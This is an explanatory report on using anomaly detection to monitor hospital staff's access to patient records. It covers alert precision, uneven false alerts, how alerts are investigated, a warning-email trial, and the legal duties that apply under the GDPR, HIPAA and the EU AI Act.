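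Both companies also report that customers reviewed 14 fewer cases a month while finding as many violations. This claim is more useful because a hospital could check it, but a drop from 500 cases to 486 would mean much less than a drop from 20 to 6. Rosenberg is more candid about older systems, saying that a compliance officer may review dozens or hundreds of alerts in a week to find one violation, which is a precision of a few per cent at most.

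No independent measurement of either product's precision appears to be public, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured precision on a real hospital log.

### Choosing which alerts to read

A hospital that can review only some of its alerts might start with the most serious types, such as lookups of well-known patients. Staff who learn this could expect to get away with looking up a neighbour. Yan and colleagues (2018) treat the choice as a game between an auditor and potential snoopers. The auditor limits the time spent on each type of alert and randomly varies which type comes first, so nobody can be sure that a particular kind of lookup will go unread.

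In a test on Vanderbilt alert data, reviewing 90 of about 420 daily alerts was enough to deter every potential snooper in the model, while always starting with the most serious type of alert did badly. The result depends on invented rewards and penalties. It also assumes that snoopers know the review policy and weigh the odds of being caught, and someone who opens a sister's record in a panic probably does neither.

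The 2019 study adds on-screen warnings that an access may be investigated. In Vanderbilt's logs, 18.6% of users who saw a warning did not open the record. Some may have been snoopers who were deterred, and others staff who had a legitimate reason but wanted to avoid trouble. Yan and colleagues count deterring the second group as a drawback of the system, because a warning raised by a false alert can interfere with care.

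### Who gets the false alerts

False alerts are unlikely to fall evenly on staff. Suppose night, agency and specialist staff make 10,000 of the invented hospital's 100,000 daily accesses. Because their work looks unusual, the model flags 5.5% of their proper accesses, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's. Suppose also that misuse is equally rare in both groups and that the model catches 80% of it in each.

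| | Night, agency and specialist staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Accesses | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Improper accesses | 1 | 9 |
| True alerts | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| False alerts | About 550 | About 450 |
| Precision | 0.15% | 1.6% |

The overall false-positive rate is still 1%, so the average doesn't show the difference. The first group makes a tenth of the accesses but receives more than half of the false alerts. An alert about one of its members is also only about one-eleventh as likely to be correct. A manager who treats every alert as equally strong evidence would be unfair to this group, even if the model had no information about who belonged to it.

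No published study appears to have measured false alerts by shift, contract type, speciality or department size in a hospital, and the available evidence only hints at differences. In the Dutch hospital, 19 of the 23 unconfirmed break-glass anomalies were at night. Hoang's example of a false positive is a doctor on call at eight in the evening. At Michigan, anaesthetics and the drip nurses were among the departments with the most unexplained accesses. LOF can give a team high scores just because it is small.

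Some tests leave out the people most likely to be falsely flagged. Yan and colleagues excluded weekends and holidays because access patterns on those days differ from those on working days. That was reasonable for their experiment, but their results don't measure how often weekend staff would be falsely flagged.

Fixed rules also flag some staff more than others. The hypothetical nurse named Smith triggers the own-name flag on about 45% of her shifts. A colleague with the same workload, whose surname only one patient in 10,000 shares, would trigger it on about 0.6%. In communities where a few surnames are very common, the own-name rule could put far more suspicion on some ethnic groups than others. The neighbour rule flags staff who live close to the hospital, and in a small town it could flag almost everyone.

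Rules about departments can also miss the context. Rosenberg's example is a rule that flags anyone outside paediatrics who opens a child's record. It would flag an obstetrician following up after a birth but not a paediatric surgeon with no reason to look.

A hospital could measure these differences from its own reviews by comparing each group's alerts per 1,000 accesses and the share of those alerts that are correct. Small groups would require many months of data, since a six-person team might receive only a few alerts a year. Reviewers would also need to judge every group by the same standard, because managers may judge more legitimate accesses improper in groups whose work they understand poorly.

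### Misuse that raises no alert

The invented hospital's model misses 2 of the 10 improper accesses a day, and those misses are probably not random. Suppose instead that 9 of the 10 are brief lookups of people the staff member knows, and the model catches 5% of those. The tenth is a stolen password or bulk copying, and the model catches 95% of those. The model then produces about 1.4 true alerts a day, so recall is 14%. If it still raises 1,000 false alerts a day, precision falls to 0.14%.

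The Dutch hospital's tests had the same kind of gap. Overall recall was 72%, but recall was much lower for some types of anomaly, so the overall figure depends on the mix of anomalies tested. Because the mix of real misuse in a hospital is unknown, a test's overall recall may not apply there.

A careful snooper can also stay below the threshold on purpose. Yan and colleagues note that attackers may limit how many records they open to blend in. Most people who look up a relative don't need to plan this, because they only want one record.

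A reviewer who dismisses 50 alerts about on-call doctors as false can ask for a higher threshold for that group, which will reduce the workload. But if the higher threshold also hides an on-call doctor who reads a former partner's notes, no alert will reveal the mistake. Over time, the hospital could get fewer, more precise alerts while finding a smaller share of the misuse.

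## What happens to staff and patients after an alert?

When an alert arrives, somebody has to find out who opened the record, why, and whether the reason was good enough. NHS England's July 2026 guidance for information governance staff splits this work between several departments. The table applies that split to the invented nurse on Ward 7 whose login, 412, had a maternity patient's test results open for 50 seconds at 21:48 over an outside connection.

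| Who | Role in the guidance | What they could add here |
|---|---|---|
| Technical teams | Supply access logs and explain them | Whether the connection came from the nurse's usual laptop |
| Information governance and the data protection officer | Help assess whether the access was unlawful, advise on reporting it | Whether the rota or an appointment links her to the patient |
| Line managers | Decide local action, lead any disciplinary process | Whether her work could have required the results |
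| Human resources (HR) | Advise on discipline, handle referrals to regulators | How the hospital treated similar cases |
| Caldicott Guardian and the executive responsible for information risk | Senior oversight | A second opinion if the others disagree |
| Legal team | Advise on criminal offences and the police | Probably nothing, unless she passed the results on |

### From the alert to the interview

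The urgent possibility is a stolen password, which IT security can usually confirm or rule out from technical records. If the nurse has used the same laptop for months and passed the second login check on her phone, theft is unlikely. If the laptop is new to her account and the account has since opened the records of 40 other patients, IT security should lock it before investigating further.

Otherwise the case goes to information governance, which compares the access with the hospital's other records. Suppose the patient has never been on Ward 7, but the rota shows that the nurse worked an extra shift in maternity the previous Sunday, and the log shows that she recorded the patient's blood pressure that afternoon. This gives her a known work connection with the patient and makes it seem less likely that she was reading her sister's results. If nobody had added the extra shift to the rota,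 the same 50 seconds of access would look much more suspicious.

The rota shows only that the two had met. Whether the nurse needed the results on Tuesday night is a clinical question that IT security staff aren't trained to answer. A midwife would know whether Sunday's blood sample was still with the laboratory, whether the ward expects the nurse who took a sample to chase it, and whether the maternity team had already acted on the result. An analyst without that knowledge could mistake a conscientious check for snooping, or accept "I was following up" about a patient whom another team had taken over. In the Heraklion pilot, alerts went to an IT administrator, and the procedure had no step at which a clinician could answer such a question.

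NHS England notes that staff who work closely with a team are often best placed to spot unusual activity, so a call to the line manager can resolve many cases. But the nurse's manager runs Ward 7 and may know nothing about the Sunday shift. The manager may also be her friend or have the same habit. Line managers lead the disciplinary process, so the manager who vouches for her in the first week could be running her hearing in the sixth.

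The information governance team can reduce these problems by asking the maternity manager, without naming the nurse, whether someone who worked on the ward on Sunday would need this result on Tuesday. If the manager says yes, the team can close the case without telling any colleague that the system flagged the nurse, although on a small ward the manager will probably guess who it was.

If doubt remains, someone has to ask the nurse soon, because few people can remember months later why they opened a record for 50 seconds. Dean (2026) reports in *Investigation into NHS staff over access to teenager's records* that a Bristol trust has been asking former employees why they opened the records of Oliver McGowan, a teenager who died in 2016. Two nurses and a nursing student are under formal investigation, and a doctor who has since left the trust has self-referred to the General Medical Council,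 the doctors' regulator. Some of these accesses may be years old. An alert within days would have given anyone with a good reason a fair chance of remembering it.

### Closing the case

Suppose the nurse says she wanted to know whether the woman's infection had cleared. She had met the patient at work, but the maternity team was now looking after her and nobody had asked the nurse to check. Browne Jacobson's *New NHS guidance on unlawfully accessing patient records*, a law firm's summary, lists the records of past patients among those that staff must not open without a valid reason, so the nurse's concern isn't enough on its own to justify what she did. The hospital might close the case with advice, much as the Nottingham trust cleared someone who had opened a record for teaching but told the team not to do it again.

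Browne Jacobson explains that opening a record by mistake is not unlawful, though staff should report it as soon as possible. Reporting it also protects them, because an explanation given before an alert is easier to believe than one given afterwards.

If the access was improper, the consequences depend partly on the person's job. A registered nurse answers both to her employer and to the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which can end her right to practise. Healthcare assistants may have no such regulator, but the Royal College of Nursing, the nursing union, warns that their employers can still discipline them. According to SC Media, the NHS will report staff who open records without a legitimate reason to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the police. NHS England's guidance for information governance staff doesn't make these reports automatic. It has them advise on involving the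 ICO "where applicable" and the legal team advise on involving the police.

Patients may also be told about an alert. In its November letter, the ICO asks hospitals to consider the effect on the person whose record it was and to keep them informed. If a hospital tells patients about every alert on the day it happens, it will mostly alarm them about legitimate accesses. But if it waits until the end of a three-month investigation, a woman could go three months without knowing that a violent former partner has her new address. It seems reasonable to wait in ordinary cases and to tell the patient at once when the access could put someone in danger.

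Patients can also start a case themselves. *If you're worried creeps, voyeurs, or ghouls have snooped*, a guide from the campaign group medConfidential, advises them to write to the chief executive and the Caldicott Guardian and ask whether anyone opened their record in particular months. The group reasons that a letter to senior staff is harder to resolve quietly. Calderdale and Huddersfield NHS Foundation Trust's *A reminder to think twice before looking at healthcare records* tells staff that an audit shows what they viewed, how often and when. Finding out who opened a record is easy, but deciding whether each access was legitimate takes far longer.

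### What investigators told the National Data Guardian

Hospitals often lack the staff for that second step. On 30 November 2026 Dr Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises on confidentiality in health and social care in England, published a report called *Confidentiality Matters*. Her team held conversations and workshops with health and care professionals, information governance experts and Caldicott Guardians, according to *Understanding inappropriate access to health and care records by staff* (2026). *Confidentiality Matters* sets out nine themes and deliberately makes no recommendations.

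In the National Data Guardian's *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), Byrne reports that contributors told her checking the activity flagged by monitoring software takes considerable time and expertise, which organisations don't always have. A hospital can underestimate the shortage if it plans only for first checks. For example, the hospital that set its threshold to produce 30 cases a week did so because its reviewers had 15 hours and a first check took half an hour. If ten of those cases also need an hour each of calls to managers, and three need eight hours each of interviews and written findings, the total is 15 + 10 + 24 = 49 hours, and the hospital would fall 34 hours further behind every week.

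Contributors also said that incidents often come to light only when a patient complains or a colleague notices something. Byrne concludes that organisations may have only a partial picture of the problem and that nobody knows its true scale.

Information governance and HR often have different priorities in the same case, which Byrne attributes to their different frameworks and pressures. For example, a privacy officer might want to record the breach and tell the patient this week, while HR has to give the employee a fair hearing and may worry about a ward already short of nurses. NHS England says HR should involve information governance and the data protection officer throughout.

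Byrne's evidence comes mainly from interviews and workshops with people who manage these cases. It is good evidence of how investigations go wrong, but not of how often, and staff who were investigated and cleared might describe the process differently. She also argues against blaming a few "bad apples", since behaviour, culture and technology all play a part. Arnold calls the problem primarily cultural. If they are right, a hospital that only disciplines individuals after alerts will keep having new cases.

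### A warning email on the same night

A hospital can also warn staff before it investigates. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, tested this at a large American academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, its monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened records of patients they were not treating. The researchers randomly selected 219 of them to receive an email the night they were flagged. It said that the hospital had identified them as opening a record without a known work purpose, and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email, and the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended.

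| | Email | No email |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 219 | 225 |
| Staff who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Of these, to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Improper accesses per person, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

Jiang and colleagues describe this as 95% effectiveness in preventing repeats. The 90 repeat offenders in the group without emails went back between three and four times each on average, nearly always to the same patient. The Michigan software treats an earlier access as the explanation for a later one, so it could have classed almost all of these repeats as explained.

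The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but describes random selection, and the registration, copied in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, lists it as randomised. The methods section also mentions a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to the emails and presumably came from another paper. The lead sponsor was Protenus, which sells monitoring software and identifies Culbertson as its chief executive and co-founder. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap between 2% and 40%, but a single trial with a commercial sponsor needs repeating elsewhere.

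The result covers only the deterrence of people whom a hospital has already caught, so it doesn't show whether emails deter staff who have never received one. It also doesn't measure how well the system detects misuse. The hospital later confirmed every flagged access as improper, so the 444 include no false positives, and the researchers did not count misuse that the system missed. They used the same system to count repeats, so a warned nurse who asked a colleague to open a record for her would have been counted as a success.

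The email went out before that confirmation, so a hospital that copied this approach with the 30% precision reported by the University of Rochester would send 70 of every 100 emails to people who had done nothing wrong. An email that asked for the reason for the access, and said that there is usually a good one, might deter snoopers nearly as well, but the trial didn't test this.

More monitoring may weaken the deterrent effect of punishment. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports a survey at one medical centre in Taiwan. The more monitoring staff perceived, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to follow the privacy policy. The researchers recommend telling staff about monitoring and keeping it as unintrusive as possible. The survey measured intentions in a convenience sample, so it is weak evidence about what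 staff actually do.

### Measured harms and feared ones

Staff may feel stressed or under suspicion after a false alert, and may become reluctant to open records they should read. These effects are plausible, but no published study appears to have measured stress or avoidance of records among wrongly flagged staff.

The closest measurement comes from Vanderbilt, where 18.6% of warned users did not open the record, but that figure doesn't separate deterred snoopers from staff with a legitimate reason.

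The nursing union's evidence is about investigations generally. In RCN Magazine's *Why inappropriate access to patient records is a professional risk* (2026), the union's senior legal officer, Emma Dmitriev, reports that many nursing staff referred to the union over their fitness to practise feel shame. She links the shame to their knowledge that they had invaded someone's privacy, so we learn little from this about staff who were innocent. Dmitriev doesn't object to monitoring. She advises nurses to be open and admit wrongdoing, and says that if opening a record feels wrong, it probably is.

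That rule works for a neighbour's notes, but it is harder to apply to staff who are curious because they want to do their job better. According to the magazine, wondering what happened to a patient after a transfer doesn't justify opening the record. Dmitriev adds that staff who say they looked up well-known patients after their deaths in order to learn can seem disingenuous, given how much anonymised teaching material exists. But an emergency doctor who sent a patient home with chest pain can't find out from anonymised material whether that patient came back with a heart attack.

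Some of this access is permitted. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals* allows reflective practice, in which clinicians review their own past work, if it follows the organisation's arrangements. The National Data Guardian has also issued a statement on reflective practice with safeguards and limits. Staff may also need a record to answer a complaint or investigate a safety incident, even if they never treated the patient. None of these reasons appears in the audit log, so a fixed rule or a model may flag a doctor who opens a former patient's inactive record to review a diagnosis missed last year. A hospital could let staff enter "reflective practice" or "complaint" as they open the record, then check a sample of those entries.

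Reluctance to open records could do the most direct harm at handover. The model may flag a nurse who reads about the next day's patients the evening before, and after one uncomfortable interview she may stop. She then starts her shift knowing less about her patients, and the log does not record why. A hospital could look for this by comparing, before and after monitoring begins, how often clinicians open the records of patients they discharged or will soon receive. A drop would not necessarily mean harm, because some of the lost accesses might have been snooping.

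Much of the harm from false alerts depends on how the hospital checks them. With 30 cases a week, 70% of them false, a hospital would wrongly flag about 1,100 cases a year. If information governance can clear most of these by checking the rota, without contacting anyone, few staff will ever know. If every case begins with an email to the manager, roughly one in five staff at a 5,000-person hospital would come under false suspicion each year, assuming nobody is flagged twice. A manager who receives three alerts about the same night nurse may come to think of her as a problem, even though all three were cleared and showed only that she works nights.

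### The case for monitoring

Breaches also harm patients. Byrne writes that her concern began some years ago, when the victim of a malicious breach contacted her. Someone had misused information from the record to cause deliberate harm, and the victim and their family suffered considerable distress. As she understood it, the organisation's first response fell well short of what the breach deserved. To that patient, a nurse's discomfort at being asked about 50 seconds of activity would seem minor.

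Byrne also warns that people who don't trust the service may withhold details that staff need to treat them safely. Both this fear and the fear that nurses will stop opening records are about people quietly avoiding something, and both are equally hard to measure in any one hospital. Neither should be given more weight just because it is more familiar.

Monitoring also matters to staff because they are patients too. NHS England points out that colleagues may be more likely to look at the records of staff who are treated where they work. A nurse who has a miscarriage or addiction treatment at her own hospital has hundreds of colleagues who could technically open her record. A good log can also clear staff who are wrongly suspected. If someone uses a doctor's unlocked computer to look up a neighbour, the recorded times and devices may show that the doctor was in theatre.

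### Feeding the answers back to the model

Each closed case also provides a label, which a hospital that starts with an unsupervised model can use to improve it. *A Hybrid Density-Based Outlier Detection Model for Privacy* (Boddy, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) describes the Liverpool group's version, called human-in-the-loop machine learning. An outlier detector picks out unusual activity and an analyst reviews it, with the aim that the analysis keeps improving. The system found 145 anomalous behaviours in the hospital's 1,007,727 log lines, or 0.014%, so the analyst's list would be short. Whether the feedback helps is still unclear from this work, because nobody could check the flags against real people.

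The team might store each case as a row of features with a label, 1 for improper and 0 for legitimate. After a few hundred cases, it could train a second model on those rows and use the predicted probability of improper access to reorder the outlier detector's queue. If on-call doctors' cases keep turning out to be legitimate, similar cases move down. The system is then partly supervised, so weaknesses in the labels affect its rankings.

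Suppose two departments have the same rate of misuse, but the outlier model happens to send reviewers 20 cases a week from department A and ten from department B. If one in ten of these cases is improper in both departments, reviewers confirm two in A and one in B. A system that ranks departments by confirmed cases then rates A as twice as bad and keeps sending most of its cases from there. If it sends all 30 from A, reviewers find no misuse in B because they review none of its cases. With the 20/10 split, the share of reviewed cases that were improper is the same in both departments, although three confirmed cases are too few to make even that comparison reliable.

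Unfinished cases also distort the labels. For example, reviewers might confirm six of 30 cases as improper and nine as legitimate, then run out of time and close the other 15. If five of those 15 were improper but the team files them all as legitimate, training teaches the model to treat 5 of the 11 improper cases as normal. The apparent precision is 20% when the true figure is 37%. This mistake is most likely in the hospitals Byrne describes, where staff lack the time to check alerts. Hospitals can avoid it by labeling unfinished cases "not established" and leaving them out of training.

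Managers' judgments also affect the labels. If one ward manager accepts "I was just checking on her" and another refers a similar case to HR, the model may learn to score their staff differently for the same behavior. Having a second person judge some of the cases without knowing the ward would show how much that person and the managers disagree.

The hospital also needs to label some cases that the model rates as less suspicious, or it will never find out when the model is wrong about them. It could give five of its 30 weekly review slots to cases picked at random from just below the threshold. Those reviews will probably confirm less misuse than the five they replace, so a privacy officer with a backlog will be tempted to drop them.

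## What does the law require of a hospital that monitors its staff this way?

A hospital has legal duties to detect improper access to patients' records and to monitor its staff no more closely than necessary. In Europe, both duties come from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, including a patient's medical history and, to some extent, what an employee does at work. More detailed laws build on it, and most set a goal without specifying what software to use.

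### The duty to check the log

*I v Finland* (2008), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a nurse with HIV who was a patient at the hospital where she worked. In the early 1990s she began to suspect that colleagues had read her diagnosis in the patient register, which staff could open freely. When she asked who had looked, the hospital could show only the five most recent consultations, listed by department rather than by person, and it deleted that list when the file went back to the archive. The Finnish courts rejected her claim because she could not prove that anyone had looked.

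The Strasbourg court found unanimously that Finland had violated Article 8. It reasoned that stricter access limits, or a log of everyone who opened the file, would have left the applicant less disadvantaged in the Finnish courts, and that a right to claim compensation afterwards was not enough. The judgment gives hospitals a strong reason to keep a full log, but it does not require anyone to search that log for unusual activity.

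The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and regulators read this as including regular checks. In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority fined HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, €460,000 after dozens of employees had read a celebrity's record. The authority found that the hospital did not review its logs regularly enough and let staff log in without a second proof of identity. A court later cut the fine to €350,000. Norway's regulator fined a hospital 750,000 kroner for keeping extracts from patient records in folders with no access control or logging between 2013 and 2019, according to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA imposes administrative fine to Østfold HF Hospital* (2020).

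American law is more explicit. The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and to review audit logs and access reports regularly. It doesn't specify how often or by what method they must do these reviews. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million to settle a case in which someone had used a former employee's login for a year without anyone noticing. One of the government's main complaints was that Memorial had failed to review activity records.

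The US health department proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025. It would require hospitals to monitor activity in real time, identify signs of unauthorised use and alert staff to them. The existing rule applies until a final rule replaces it.

Italy comes closest to requiring anomaly detection. In 2015 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, issued guidelines on records shared between departments of one hospital (*Linee guida in materia di dossier sanitario*). They state that hospitals must set up alerts for anomalous or risky behaviour by staff, such as alerts on the number, type or timing of accesses. People who do not handle patients' health data must carry out and document the checks, and the hospital must keep logs for at least 24 months, including logs of view-only accesses.

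Italian hospitals could satisfy that wording with a simple count and a fixed limit, without machine learning. The authority issued formal orders on only two points, patients' right to see accesses and the reporting of breaches. The alerts are in the guidance around those orders, although the text uses "must". Undated slides from Astrid, an Italian policy foundation, list automatic alerts among the current problem areas. They also cover penalties imposed under the GDPR, so the difficulty persisted for some years after the guidelines were issued.

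### What UK health leaders must confirm

The ICO's letter of 12 November 2026 creates no new law, but it asks over 200 health leaders to vouch personally for how they meet the existing one. Each must confirm that the organisation is doing four things:

- controlling who can see records, which includes reviewing and removing access;
- spotting suspicious access with effective monitoring and audit systems;
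- making sure that every member of staff knows the rules and the consequences of breaking them;
- investigating suspected cases promptly, considering the effect on the patient and acting on proven wrongdoing.

Leaders who have not reviewed these areas in the past six months have until about 12 February 2027 to do so. The ICO will use the responses to decide its next steps.

An anomaly detector helps with only the second of the four, and it makes the fourth harder if it produces more alerts than the hospital can investigate. A chief executive who has bought a detector but left its alerts unread could not honestly give the whole assurance.

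### The duty to limit surveillance

Employees have rights under Article 8 too. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. It held that national courts must ask whether the employer gave notice of the monitoring, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked and what happened to the employee as a result. The court added that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to zero.

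In its July 2026 guidance, NHS England tells hospitals that opening records is part of a staff member's job and that "there should be no expectation that this activity is private". It also says hospitals should explain in their policies that they monitor it. The privacy claim is hard to dispute for a single access, since a nurse opens a record on the hospital's behalf and the patient has a strong interest in knowing why.

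The hospital's legal position is weaker when a model draws inferences from thousands of accesses. Login 412's history shows when the nurse takes breaks, how long she spends on each screen and how often she connects from home. She may accept that the hospital can ask about any line in the log and still object to a profile of her habits. Notice makes the monitoring fairer, but it is one of several considerations under *Bărbulescu*.

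The GDPR first requires a lawful basis, and the choice affects what staff can do about the monitoring.

| Lawful basis | When it fits | Effect on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | The law requires the hospital to check access | No right to object |
| Public task | A public hospital monitors as part of its official functions | May object; the hospital must then show compelling grounds |
| Legitimate interests | A private hospital, after weighing its interests against those of staff | Same right to object |
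| Consent | Hardly ever, because staff cannot freely refuse their employer | Could withdraw, so a snooper could opt out |

The log also reveals patients' health, for example that someone was in the maternity unit, so the hospital needs a further justification under the GDPR's rules on sensitive data.

Every legal basis in the table except consent requires the monitoring to be necessary, so a detector's test results matter legally. A hospital cannot easily call a detector necessary for catching single nosy lookups if the detector ranks them only slightly better than chance, as happened at Vanderbilt. It could make a much better case for using the same detector against stolen passwords and bulk copying, and fixed rules to flag lookups of neighbours and relatives. It should also be able to explain why it needs a personal baseline when a group baseline would be less intrusive.

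The hospital must work through these questions in a data protection impact assessment before the monitoring starts. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk for people, and systematic monitoring of employees that involves sensitive data very likely qualifies. In the assessment, the hospital describes the system, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. It should also include the expected number of false alerts, so the invented hospital with 1,000 a day would have to explain how it will keep them from reaching managers. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, the hospital must consult the regulator before it starts monitoring.

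The hospital must also tell staff clearly why it monitors them, the lawful basis for doing so, who sees the data and how long it keeps the data. It can describe the kinds of activity it checks without publishing the exact threshold, which a careful snooper could use to stay below it.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. This would cover an automatic suspension but not an alert that leads a privacy officer to check the rota. Cases in between depend on how people use the score. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A manager who refers every case above a certain score to a hearing may therefore bring the score itself under Article 22, even though a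 human makes the referral. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the restriction for decisions that do not involve sensitive data, but keeps the person's right to learn of the decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

The ICO's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers applies the same principles in the UK. Under the guidance, employers should choose the least intrusive means, tell workers how and why they are being monitored, and monitor secretly only in exceptional cases. They should also seek the views of workers or their representatives during the impact assessment, unless they have a good reason not to.

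Elsewhere, a hospital may have to consult staff representatives before it can use the system. German law gives works councils a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Italian law on the remote monitoring of workers generally requires an agreement with unions or official permission, and the Garante Privacy expressly leaves that law in force for hospital logs. The law has an exception for tools that record access, but a model that scores people does much more than that, so the exception may not cover it. Norwegian employers must discuss control measures with elected representatives as early as possible. Havtil's *Veileder om kontroll og overvåking* (2019) describes monitoring at work as a conflict between the employer's need for control and the employee's privacy.

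### Is the monitor a high-risk system under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. Point 4(b) covers AI that employers use to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The Act counts a trained model as AI but not rules that people write by hand, so most of NHS England's flags would fall outside it if an EU hospital adopted them.

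The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support two readings of a hospital monitor.

On one reading, anomaly detection on audit logs is worker monitoring. The draft treats "monitor" and "evaluate" as alternatives, so it covers a system that does either systematically, whether or not the system affects pay or hours. It defines behaviour to include "adherence or potential adherence to workplace rules" and gives employee risk profiling as its example. Giving a privacy officer a score for how likely the user of login 412 is to have broken the confidentiality rules fits that description closely.

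On the other reading, the system is a security tool. The draft excludes systems that employers use exclusively to meet external legal duties, such as logging transactions under market abuse rules, and a hospital can point to its duty to keep records secure. The draft also excludes systems that serve purely to protect property and company assets, but that exclusion fits less well because the main interest at stake is the patient's privacy.

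The dispute is about the word "exclusively", because the exclusion for legal duties doesn't apply if the employer also uses the system to evaluate people for employment purposes. A confirmed alert often leads to a disciplinary hearing, which could count as such an evaluation. A hospital could reply that banks also dismiss the insider dealers they find in their transaction logs, so the exclusion would cover almost nothing if disciplining staff always ruled it out. But the Commission's example is a log, which records everyone in the same way, while an anomaly detector ranks people by suspicion, so whether the exclusion applies probably depends on the system's design.

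| Design | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules written by people | Outside the Act |
| Model that scores accesses solely to meet the legal duty; only the privacy office sees alerts | Arguably not high-risk |
| Model that ranks employees and sends the list to their managers | High-risk |
| Any model whose scores also feed appraisals | High-risk |
| Model that warns only the staff member and tells nobody else | Probably not high-risk |

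The last row follows from a passage on systems that support workers in their tasks and flag problems only to those workers. The emails in Jiang and colleagues' trial would not qualify, because the hospital kept its own list of the people it had warned.

A high-risk system remains high-risk when a human reviews its output. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, and that oversight is itself a duty for high-risk systems. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Building a baseline of one person's habits is profiling in the ordinary GDPR sense, since it analyses behaviour at work. Splitting the software does not avoid the classification either, because under the draft an anomaly detector is assessed together with any separate case-ranking program it feeds.

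The provider's stated purpose decides the system's risk class, so it matters whether the contract describes the product as a security tool. If the hospital then uses it to evaluate staff, the hospital can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. A hospital that trains its own model is both provider and user from the start.

The draft is not binding, and its consultation closed on 23 June 2026. The law firm Jones Day expects the final version to become the benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Until then, a hospital that plans to score named staff would be prudent to prepare for its system to be classed as high-risk.

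Under that status, the provider must manage risks, govern the training data, document the system, and test its accuracy and security. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. Public hospitals must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

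In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| System | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Put into service on or after 2 December 2027 | At once |
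| Older, with a significant design change from that date | Once the change is made |
| Older, unchanged, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Older, unchanged, for other users | Not under the transitional rule |

A private hospital that installs a monitor in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might therefore avoid the requirements, while a public hospital with the same product has until August 2030 to comply. Monthly retraining on new logs is probably not a significant design change, but replacing an outlier method with a neural network could well be one.

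Two other changes matter whatever the system's risk class. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, a weaker duty than the earlier one to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The European Union has also extended the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias beyond developers of high-risk systems to include organisations that use AI. A hospital could rely on this to check whether false alerts affect one ethnic group more than others, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

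### How Norway analyses its logs

Norwegian law partly settles whether hospitals have a lawful basis for this monitoring. Section 22 of the Patient Records Act requires hospitals to control access to records, log it and check it afterwards. Other provisions forbid staff from reading records without a care-related or other legal reason.

Oslo University Hospital tested automated analysis over a decade ago. In Grimnes's 2013 slides on the pilot, *Mønstergjenkjenningsprosjektet ved Oslo universitetssykehus*, the hospital's privacy adviser says the existing checks relied on random samples, complaints from patients who had seen their log, and spot checks on celebrities. Random samples found improper access only by luck, and complaints rarely uncovered any. The celebrity checks worked best but did nothing for the average patient.

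The pilot scored about 7.3 million accesses from the second half of 2011, counting repeated accesses by one employee to one patient within an hour as a single access. It assumed that normal accesses are probably legitimate. An access scored higher if the employee opened a colleague's record, if the combination of employee, patient and department was unusual, or if it fell outside the patient's period of care, and lower if the employee then wrote something in the record. Grimnes gives the example of a geriatrician who opens a child's record. A fixed rule might flag this access, but the statistical method would give it a low score if the child's normal treatment called for geriatric advice and such accesses were common.

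The team presented 33 accesses to the heads of clinics, who pursued 29 of them (88%), and the findings gave grounds for a written warning. This rate is not comparable with the 30% of cases that proved to be violations at the University of Rochester, because not all of the 29 accesses were improper and the team chose only the most striking ones from millions. The pilot is still rare evidence that managers found such a list worth pursuing. Staff representatives sat on the pilot's steering group.

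The regional health authority for south-eastern Norway later ran a project to introduce the method, which it calls statistical log analysis. Grimnes, Elde and Husevåg (2022) explain in their slides, *FHIR AuditEvent*, that the project limited the purpose to finding accesses that break the snooping provisions, although hospitals may also use the system to improve access control and logging. They also state that the analysis needs as much information as possible about what users do in the record system, which is in tension with the GDPR's rule that organisations collect only what they need. The project did specify that the log should hold only actions for which a user can be held responsible, such as clicks and edits, with background activity in the software kept in a separate log.

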